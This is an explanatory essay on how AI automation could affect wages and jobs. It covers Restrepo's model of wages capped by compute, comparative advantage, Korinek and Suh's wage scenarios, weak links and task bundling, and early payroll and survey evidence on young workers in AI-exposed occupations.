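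Amodei doubts that physical work would be safe from automation for long. Machines already do much of the work in factories and will soon do much of the driving, and he expects capable AI to speed up robot design and to control the robots. Anthropic reports that its newest model scored 64.9 percent on a test of robot control, up from 27.6 percent for the previous one. However, the test takes place in a simulation, which has only the physical difficulties, such as slippery surfaces, that programmers include. A country would also still have to build the robots. Of the three claims, this one has the least evidence for or against it.

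### What people would earn if AI could do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to pay if all three claims turn out to be true. Restrepo, who developed the earlier model with Acemoglu, sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute (computing resources), and that compute keeps growing without limit.

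Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it stayed fixed while everything else grew, its price would rise sharply. Supplementary work can stay fixed without limiting growth. His suggested examples include crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and possibly that of academic economists.

In this economy AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people could supply energy, for instance, energy would become so scarce and expensive as the rest of the economy grew that it would pay to spend compute on it instead. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people. Total output is then

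Y = A(Q + ΣCEU·H) + N

Q is the amount of compute and A is the output that one unit of it produces. H is the number of people with a given skill, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replace one of them at the most demanding thing they do. The Σ sums over all the skills that compete with AI. N is the output of people who do supplementary work that nobody has automated.

Imagine a town of 100 workers, each of whom one unit of compute could replace. A unit of compute produces $50,000 a year, and to begin with there is no supplementary work, so N is zero. An employer would never pay a worker more than $50,000, because compute could do the job for that. Competition between employers stops the wage from falling below it. Here is what happens as the town buys more compute:

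| Units of compute | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

Output grows fiftyfold while the wage stays the same. Everyone in the town is still employable, but almost all the income goes to whoever owns the computers.

Now suppose ten of the workers run guesthouses and earn $30,000 each, which makes N $300,000. Their work is supplementary, and AI doesn't do it. But if demand for guesthouses pushed the owners' pay above $50,000, it would be worth using compute to run them, and pay would stop rising at that point. These jobs survive because they pay too little to be worth automating, so they give people work but no way to share in the growth.

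The last column of the table also implies a minimum cost of going back. If the town switched off its computers, it could produce at most what its workers now earn. It would lose at least half its income if the labour share were 50 percent, and at least 99 percent if the share were 1 percent. Hardly any electorate would accept a 99 percent loss, so full reversal would then be impossible in practice even if every worker had kept their skills and every employer were willing to hire. Reserving a single occupation for people would cost far less.

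The world is a long way from the bottom row. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10^21, a figure from 2023. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold from that 2023 level to match people, which would take at least sixteen years if it doubled every year. Much office work probably needs far less computing than a whole brain does, in which case the labour share would fall sooner and the cap on wages would be lower.

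That last possibility matters because the steady wage depends on Restrepo's assumption that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. If programmers kept finding ways to do an accountant's job with less compute, the accountant's wage would keep falling too. Scientific progress would push wages up. In a second version of the model, AI also does research, which raises what each unit of compute and each worker can produce. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and research added 10 percent a year to productivity, output would grow by about 30 percent a year and wages by 10 percent. Workers would get rich quickly, but their share of output would still shrink towards zero.

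### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries in 1817. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because the gains depend on what each country gives up to make one good instead of another. The same reasoning applies to people and AI.

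Suppose one unit of compute can draft either 1,000 contracts or 100 patient care plans in a day, and a person can draft one of either. AI is better at both, but each care plan it writes uses compute that could have drafted ten contracts, while a person who writes a care plan gives up only one contract. So it makes sense to leave some care plans to people, however good the AI becomes.

The most an employer would pay a person for this job depends on the rent of that unit. A person who writes one care plan saves a hundredth of a day's use of the unit, so the plan is worth up to $100 to the employer if the unit rents for $10,000 a day, and up to $10 if the rent falls to $1,000. A country could install a million more units and become vastly richer, but a day of the person's work would still save only a hundredth of a day's use of one unit. Comparative advantage therefore guarantees that people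 will have something useful to do, but not that their wages will grow or even be enough to live on.

Amodei adds that small costs can eliminate the trade. If it costs $12 a day to manage and insure a person whose work is worth $10, nobody will hire them. Leontief's horses were in roughly this position by 1950, when they could still pull carts but their work was often worth less than their feed.

Complete specialisation, with AI leaving certain goods to people, would not let them escape the cap for long. In slides for his paper, Restrepo imagines a world in which AI makes the bread and people make the wine. The supply of bread would grow with compute while the supply of wine stayed the same. People would soon have more bread than they could eat and would pay almost anything for wine, so somebody would put AI to work on making it. Ricardo's principle allows for this, since a large enough country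 may produce both goods itself and set the price of each. Work would stay outside the cap only if AI could not supply it at any price, or if customers refused to accept it from AI.

### Four paths for wages

Restrepo focuses on where the economy ends up, while Korinek and Suh simulate the years before that. They rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing it takes to automate them. They assume that the level of complexity machines can handle rises steadily, and they vary how the remaining tasks are distributed across the higher levels. In two of their scenarios, human tasks have a maximum complexity, so machines can eventually do all of them.

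| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, for ever | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

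The size of the collapse depends on the model's starting values. They imply a wage of about 1.40 in the model's units, which falls 64 percent to 0.5.

Wages can collapse well before machines can do every task. As automation spreads, workers crowd into the remaining tasks until an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. In Korinek and Suh's model, this happens when 82 percent of tasks can be automated, given the machinery the economy starts with. If the economy doubles its machinery, it happens at 90 percent, because the newly automated tasks absorb the machines and workers stay comparatively scarce. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment. The faster AI learns new tasks, the more machinery a country has to build to keep wages from falling.

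Restrepo seems to contradict them, but he compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy with no compute at all. He proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI, arguing that otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and live as they did before. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage after full automation is 0.5, exactly what it would be if machines did nothing. Today's workers earn more than that because machines already do 61 percent of the tasks and make the rest more valuable. To live as they do now, the people in the zone would have to take a good deal of machinery and land with them, and they would be bidding against the AI economy for both.

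Restrepo agrees that his proof doesn't hold if other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. But when Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals, which earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

These simulations have a single wage for everyone, so they don't show who still has a job. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats a job as a bundle of tasks that stays with a person as long as at least one of the tasks needs a person. As automation nears completion, total labour income can shrink because fewer such jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. A government that tracked only the average wage could miss the loss of jobs and labour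 income.

Which of the four paths an economy is on depends on whether some tasks can never be automated, and early data would not settle that question. Wages collapse within a few years in both the aggressive scenario and the bout of automation. They eventually start to recover in the bout of automation, but never regain their old level in the aggressive scenario.

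## Reasons some work might stay with people

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages recover from a collapse only if some tasks can never be automated. Economists have several reasons for thinking that people will keep some of their work even if AI continues to improve quickly. Some of these, if correct, would protect that work indefinitely, while others would only slow automation, though a fifteen-year delay would still matter a lot to a 50-year-old accountant.

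### Weak links

A hospital with free and perfect diagnosis would still need someone to turn patients over in bed. Economists call tasks complements when production needs all of them and doing more of one cannot make up for doing too little of another. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links, because the scarcest of them limits what the economy can produce.

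Imagine a town that produces everything it consumes with two tasks, analysis and care, and earns 50 from each. Software then makes analysis more and more plentiful, while the number of carers stays the same. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At zero, the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions. At one, each task keeps a constant share of spending. With an elasticity of one half, the town's income changes like this:

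| Amount of analysis | Total output | Earned from analysis | Earned from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 times as much | 180 | 18 | 162 |
| 99 times as much | 198 | 2 | 196 |

Output never reaches 200, however much analysis the town gets. Almost all the income goes to the carers, who work no harder than before. Analysts who lost their jobs could become carers without lowering pay much, because only the amount of care would limit output, so doubling the number of carers would nearly double output.

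If some tasks earn a share s of national income and become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and suppose that cognitive work earns a third of American income. Infinite productivity in that work would then raise output by less than a fifth. This result is very sensitive to σ. Output would rise by half if σ were 0.5, and more than triple if it were 0.75.

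Their best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily substitute for other tasks, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it. But those computers could not do the other tasks, and the question is whether AI will learn to do them.

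Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates suggest that weak links attract automation. Inventors have the most reason to work on tasks that become scarce and expensive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their later productivity growth, because most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks. The figure is rough because they had ChatGPT estimate which tasks businesses had automated by when.

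Whether weak links protect people permanently depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, workers end up with nearly all the income if machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, but the owners of machines do if machines can do everything. When the model follows the past record of American business, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years. Restrepo finds a worse outcome for the labour share because he assumes that AI can do everything, so he disagrees with Jones and Tonetti more about what AI will be able to do than about economics.

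Jones and Tonetti assume that automated tasks never return to people, so their model cannot show whether automation is reversible. They consider the assumption plausible over periods of a decade or more.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products and the country is short of radiologists. An ageing population explains part of the shortage. Another reason is that reading scans takes up only 30 percent of a radiologist's time, as the economist Luis Garicano told the writer Yascha Mounk. Radiologists spend the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and advising surgeons.

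In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can either give the AI to a worker who still does both tasks, or have the AI do its task alone and hire someone for the other. If splitting the job this way costs little, the tasks form a weak bundle. The job shrinks, and employment falls too unless lower prices attract enough new customers. If splitting the job costs a lot, the bundle is strong, and the worker keeps the whole job and a larger share of what the customer pays.

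In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano describes what makes a bundle of tasks strong. Sometimes doing one task makes a person better at another, as when a radiologist who has met the patient reads the scan more accurately. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. His co-author Yanhui Wu visited a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years and still needed human agents, because switching between the AI and a person mid-conversation cost too much.

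Suppose AI handles a call for $1 and a person handles one for $6, and the firm tries the AI first. If one call in five still needs a person, the firm saves money as long as each handover costs less than $19 in repeated questions and annoyed customers. If three calls in five need a person, a handover cost of just $2.34 makes it cheaper to have people take every call.

This protection lasts only while handovers are costly, and AI may itself make them cheaper. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano calls unbundling the real threat to workers because, if coordination gets cheaper, AI takes over more of each job and leaves work that many people could do, so pay collapses. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which a firm pays workers partly for how well they coordinate with others. Someone who is worse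 than AI at the task itself can still keep the job until AI becomes good at coordinating too. Costly handovers can also lead a firm to give AI a step that people do better, because AI already does the steps before and after it.

A strong bundle can protect the best part of a job without protecting most of the people who do it, as happened with travel agents. Online booking separated the search for flights from the rest of the job, and employment in the trade is now more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. The agents who remained moved into planning expensive trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 to 99 percent of the private-sector average. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds a similar possibility in theory, where an employer may keep the most expert job and use AI to replace the less expert job that used to supply it with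 work.

Garicano's other argument is that people have an authority AI lacks. A building contract may set a completion date without settling who goes first when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Somebody has to decide, and the loser accepts the decision more readily from a person whom the firm can sack or a court can hold liable. He concedes that AI could acquire this standing in principle, but the registries, licences and courts that give it to people took centuries to build. That is a good reason to expect human managers and auditors to remain for a long time, but a weaker reason to expect many of them, since one accountant can sign accounts that used to take ten people to prepare.

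### Whether AI takes the hard part or the easy part

In May 2026, Amodei made the hopeful remark that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent. Gans discusses this remark in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. A lawyer in that position could take on ten times as many clients, so the same number of lawyers would stay busy only if clients wanted ten times as much legal work, or if each case got more of a lawyer's attention. Gans thinks the second is possible. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can think harder about strategy, and that extra care is valuable where one poor step spoils the whole result.

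Pay also depends on how many other people can do the work that remains. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American clerical jobs that computers were expected to eliminate. Software took over filing and simple arithmetic from accounting clerks, leaving them with the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the job, and over about four decades its wages rose 39 percent while employment fell 32 percent. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over pricing and tracking, the skilled part of the job, and left counting and shelving. Wages fell 13 percent and employment grew 175 percent, though the growth of online shopping must have contributed to the rise in employment.

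Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by vocabulary, counting a task as expert if its description used rare, specialised words. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent and its employment tended to fall. They separated this from the effect of simply losing tasks, which lowers both wages and employment.

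The same tool can therefore help one worker and hurt another. AI that writes routine code automates the easy part of a senior programmer's job but the expert part of a junior's. AI that diagnoses illness could lower doctors' pay while letting nurses do more, if the medical profession allows it.

All this applies only while the job still needs a person for something. In chess, teams of a human and a computer briefly beat computers playing alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. Autor and Thompson are confident that most adults will be working in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. They take seriously the possibility that human labour will no longer be scarce, in which case it would matter little which part of the job AI had taken first.

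### Customers who want a person

People still pay to watch sprinters, even though motorcycles are faster. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them. He expects spending to move to this sector as AI makes everything else cheap, much as spending moved away from food when farming became more productive.

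Imas opens the essay, also carried by MIT FutureTech (2026), with the example of Starbucks. The coffee chain spent years automating its cafés, decided that this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. His experiments provide more controlled evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that he and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical item once they learned that randomly chosen others could not buy it. According to Garicano, Imas and Graelin Mandel found that this premium fell by half when a machine had made the item. These experiments measure the appeal of owning something exclusive, which may not extend to nursing or teaching.

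Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes one way this kind of work could support a large part of the population. Suppose there is a ceiling on how much satisfaction people can get from machine-made goods. In the essay's example, an extra unit is worth 10e^(−K) when people already have K units. Going from two units to four cuts the value of an extra one from 1.35 to 0.18, so people spend less on machine-made goods in total, even though they have twice as many. They spend the rest on concerts, matches and other things that only people can provide. This would not work if AI kept inventing new products that people wanted just as much.

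Imas uses billionaires' spending today as a guide to what everyone might buy once they are rich. A commenter on Imas's site objects that the rich of one period are a poor guide to the ordinary people of a later one. Studying the wealthy of medieval England would not have shown how much an American on $40,000 a year spends on human service. The commenter also cites the economist Hubmer's finding that technological development has lowered labour's share of income.

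Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if an AI were sufficiently better at the work. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked a human touch. In his model, enough compute can make up for the absence of a person, but it may cost more than it is worth.

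In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply that this cannot be true of athletes, because audiences pay partly to see humans struggle. Both sides seem right about their own examples. A patient mostly wants to get better and would probably switch to whatever cured more people, while a football crowd wants to see people play. Athletes would therefore be safe, but most people do not have jobs like theirs.

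The law can also require a human provider, whatever customers prefer. A rule that a licensed doctor must make every diagnosis protects doctors only as long as the legislature keeps it. Patients who could get a cheaper diagnosis from an AI would have a reason to lobby against the rule, and doctors would have a reason to defend it.

### Scarce compute and slow organisations

Even if an AI can do a job, the computing power it needs may cost more than the worker. Citadel Securities, a trading firm with money at stake in how markets react to AI, made this point in February 2026 in reply to CitriniResearch's scenario. If firms automated as quickly as the scenario describes, their demand for compute would raise its price, and they would keep their staff wherever compute cost more. In Restrepo's model, too, expensive compute raises the cap on wages.

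The last few points of accuracy can be especially expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate to make its AI. For many tasks, improving accuracy further eventually costs more than the labour it saves, so the firm automates part of the task and leaves the rest to a person.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep getting cheaper as fast as it used to. Performance per dollar in ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. The specialised chips that run AI kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Better software has done a great deal to offset the slowdown, improving language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

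One task they said might need vastly more compute was ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI scored 16 percent in 2025 and people averaged 62 percent. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The general argument could still hold for other tasks, but forecasts of which tasks will take AI too much compute have a poor record.

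The high cost of AI only delays automation if that cost keeps falling. If AI costs a thousand times as much as a worker and its price halves every year, it will be as cheap as the worker in about ten years. If its price falls tenfold a year, that will take three years. Cost would protect the worker's job permanently only if the price of AI stopped falling while people were still cheaper, which Thompson and colleagues consider possible.

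Scarce compute would at least make the change gradual. According to Restrepo, when firms know how to automate a task but lack the computers, they automate bit by bit and wages move smoothly. When computers are plentiful but the method is missing, firms automate as soon as someone finds it, and pay can drop at once. Thompson and colleagues expect some occupations to be in each position.

Firms also take time to reorganise, as AT&T did with its telephone exchanges. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A developer can run a program thousands of times to see whether it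 works, and train the next model on the results. There is no such test for whether a hospital should merge two departments, and the answer may take years to emerge.

The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores is some evidence against a lasting gap, since those projects had no simple answer to check. But clients had already written the briefs, and deciding what to ask for is often the hardest part of open-ended work. Slow organisational change protects jobs less than the difficulty of the tasks does, because a firm that is slow to change can lose its customers to a new one that never hired people to do the work.

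### Signs that the protection is failing

If weak links stopped protecting workers, the share of national income that goes to computing would rise for many years while computing kept getting cheaper. A short rise would be little evidence of this, because the share also rose during the technology boom of the late 1990s and then fell.

The tasks in strong bundles would be getting easier to separate if firms like the one in Hangzhou began passing customers back and forth between AI and people without trouble, or if insurers agreed to cover audits that no accountant had signed. Wages and employment would also start to fall together in occupations where they used to move in opposite directions, because that happens when a job loses tasks faster than the remaining expertise gains value.

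A preference for human providers is failing to keep work with people if customers who have tried both people and AI will no longer pay extra for a person. Where the law requires a human, the warning sign is that each professional signs off a growing number of cases.

Scarce compute does not protect workers in an occupation once AI does the whole job for less than their wage, including the cost of checking its work. After that, only firms' slowness to reorganise delays automation, and the delay will be short if new firms with very few staff start taking customers from the old ones.

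## What labour-market data show so far

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, economists have been looking for AI's effects in employment records. Most compare occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. One common measure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a person could finish in half the time with a language model or software built on one. That share is high for bookkeeping clerks and low for construction workers.

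What the records should contain depends on what has been happening:

| | AI has had little effect | The fallback works | The fallback is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in exposed occupations | Grow like other jobs | Fall behind | Fall behind |
| People who would have held those jobs | Mostly still get them | Find other work at similar pay | Find worse-paid work, or none |
| New kinds of work | Appear at the usual rate | Employ enough people, and last | Employ too few, or soon go to AI |

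In the first few years, temporary and lasting displacement are hard to tell apart. Someone whom an insurer would once have hired as a claims handler does not appear in any count of job losses. If she takes a job in a café, she counts as employed, whether the job is a stopgap before a new career or the best she will ever get. New work also reaches the statistics late, because someone who starts a company may work alone for a year or two before hiring anyone.

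Many employers have only just started using AI. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report that 45 percent of employed American adults used generative AI for their job by the second quarter of 2026, up from 33 percent in mid-2024. The share of businesses using AI is lower. In a Census Bureau survey, 3.7 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent did in October 2025. The bureau then asked a broader question, about AI use in any business function, and the share rose from 17 percent at first to 24 percent by October 2026.

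### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

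Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show nothing comparable. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew about 10 percent.

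This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into the most exposed jobs, not because they sacked more of them. Hiring and departures have slowed since 2022, and young workers' departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Routine office work shrank in much the same way in earlier decades.

The way people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on conversations with its model Claude, which Claude classifies as automation or augmentation. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Augmentation was not associated with slower growth for this age group, and it was associated with slightly faster growth among workers aged 41 to 49. The data cover only one company's users, but this is the study's best evidence that AI is involved,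 because there is no obvious reason why a general slowdown in hiring would vary with how people use a chatbot.

Base pay has hardly diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI. AI may be taking over the expert part of some jobs and the easy part of others, pushing wages in opposite directions so that the effects cancel out. Or employers may be slow to change salaries. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up more of the pay in many of the best-paid exposed jobs.

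The gap is large for the workers affected but too small to stand out in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and in 2022, 57 percent of them were in the two groups most exposed to AI. The missing jobs therefore come to at most about 1.2 percent of the sample's employment that year, while total employment grew by about 6 percent.

### Rival explanations

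Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and several other changes happened at about the same time. For example, interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which gave firms a reason to hire less. Economists at Google attributed the gap to this rise, according to Fortune (2026).

But higher interest rates hurt industries such as construction, where AI exposure is low. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, employment of young workers in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations still fell 17.8 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 17.9 points without the adjustment. Their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected producers of goods, so it may miss some of the effect on offices. The timing is better evidence against interest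 rates as the cause, because the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall.

Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and later cutbacks therefore appear to explain little of it.

A broader version of the overhiring argument is harder to dismiss, because exposed occupations of all kinds boomed in 2020. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, could be a return to normal. Overhiring explains the 17 points since then only if employers greatly overcorrected.

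Remote work is another possible explanation, perhaps because beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. In the ADP records, however, doing so shrinks the gap only a little, and the gap also exists among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

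One adjustment, comparing occupations with a similar share of graduates, halves the gap from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. The interpretation depends on why graduates' jobs have done badly. If the pandemic damaged students' education, AI may account for only the smaller gap. If the reason is that AI is good at the written knowledge universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

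Data from occupations that employ few graduates give the second reading some support. In these occupations too, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and employment in the two groups of jobs also diverged for workers up to the age of 30. AI has probably caused some of the gap, but the evidence does not show whether it has caused most of it.

SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Esposito and Zhang cite a tracker by the data company Revelio Labs, which applied the same method to online profiles. The tracker put the gap at 20 percent for the youngest workers in August 2026 and 7 percent for workers of all ages. If the 7 percent figure is right, the effect has begun to reach experienced workers, but the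 ADP records do not show this.

### Studies that find no effect

In 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs it could most easily automate. They found that the mix of occupations across the American labour market had stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab repeated its analysis on 14 October 2026 and again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

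The Budget Lab's result does not contradict the payroll study, since a gap equal to about 1 percent of jobs would be easy to miss in data on all workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves find no widespread job losses. The Budget Lab's result is evidence against AI having already caused mass unemployment, but it leaves open whether AI has made careers harder to start.

A more demanding test looks only at people who have just left university. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to recent graduates in earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without a degree. A broader rate, which includes people who want a job but do not count as unemployed, was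 nearly two percentage points higher but also showed no significant increase.

Their data come from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy for small groups, so it could miss a modest effect. It also counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a waiter as employed. The survey result makes it less likely that AI has left many graduates without any work, but it does not show what kind of work graduates found.

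The best-known result from outside the United States comes from Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who analysed Danish administrative records in 2025. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after AI adoption and could rule out a change of more than 2 percent, as Esposito and Zhang report. The estimate is much more precise than most in this field, but it covers only two years, and the AI that Danish workers used then could do far less than current models.

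Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that unemployment figures and benefit claims are poor at isolating AI's effects, because disasters, recessions and the seasons also move them. Company announcements are no better at isolating those effects. According to Fortune, Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and January 2026 while investing heavily in AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the cuts were due to AI or to bureaucracy.

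### Where the missing recruits went

The fallback depends more on what happens to the people who would have held exposed jobs than on how many of those jobs disappear. The ADP figures provide partial evidence on this. The decline in exposed jobs took about 6 percentage points off total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds, but growth in less exposed jobs added back about 4, so the total fell by only 1.9 percent. Over the same period, employment grew in every older age group.

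The records count jobs, so they don't show that two-thirds of the missing recruits found other work. The young people in the growing occupations may be different people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no meaningful change in the rate at which workers moved between more and less exposed occupations. If people are turning to other occupations, they are doing so mainly when they take their first jobs, as did the young women who might have become telephone operators.

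Those women mostly found work that paid about as well, but today's graduates seem to be doing worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their degree subject is to AI. Among those with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

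This is the most direct evidence so far on where people go, and they seem to have a weak fallback rather than none. Most of these graduates still found work, but some of them took worse jobs than their predecessors had. The figures cover only the start of their careers. People who begin in a bad year sometimes catch up, and it will take several more years to find out whether these graduates do.

The ADP records may overstate how far young workers' employment has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, it fell only 2.2 points behind, which could be due to chance. Both sources show gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They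 disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing about 25 points faster than unexposed ones.

If that is right, some young people who would once have become bank analysts may now be doing similar work for hospitals, schools and public agencies. The move would protect them only until hospitals and schools adopted AI as banks have. However, the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, and without the weights the 25-point difference shrinks by about half.

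There is less evidence on people who already had jobs. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) look for AI-related job losses in unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the tracker's findings as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California. A claim records that someone lost a job, but not what they did next.

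### Whether AI has created many jobs

New kinds of work are appearing, but nobody has a good count of the people doing them. According to the Revelio Labs tracker, the number of people in AI-related roles grew 19 percent between November 2022 and August 2026, compared with 3 percent for all other roles. The growth rate doesn't show how many people hold these roles. Another study that Esposito and Zhang cite covered nearly all American job advertisements from 2019 to March 2025. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for routine roles fell 13 percent, while those for analytical, technical and creative roles rose 20 percent. But not every advertisement leads to a hire, and many of these roles are not new.

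Surveys give a much larger number. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 American workers in summer 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI.

If the 6 percent held for the whole American workforce, it would mean roughly ten million new jobs, which is hard to believe. One of the survey's examples was labelling data for AI, and Esposito and Zhang estimate that all the contractors who do such work for AI developers amount to tens of thousands of full-time workers. Many respondents were probably thinking of an ordinary job that now involves AI. The 3 percent is probably too low, since people who never got an interview cannot know whether AI was the reason.

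Some new work may be growing outside payrolls. The number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private employers added a net 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time. Some owners may be using AI to build something new, while others may describe themselves as consultants because they could not find a salaried job. The count does not distinguish between these groups.

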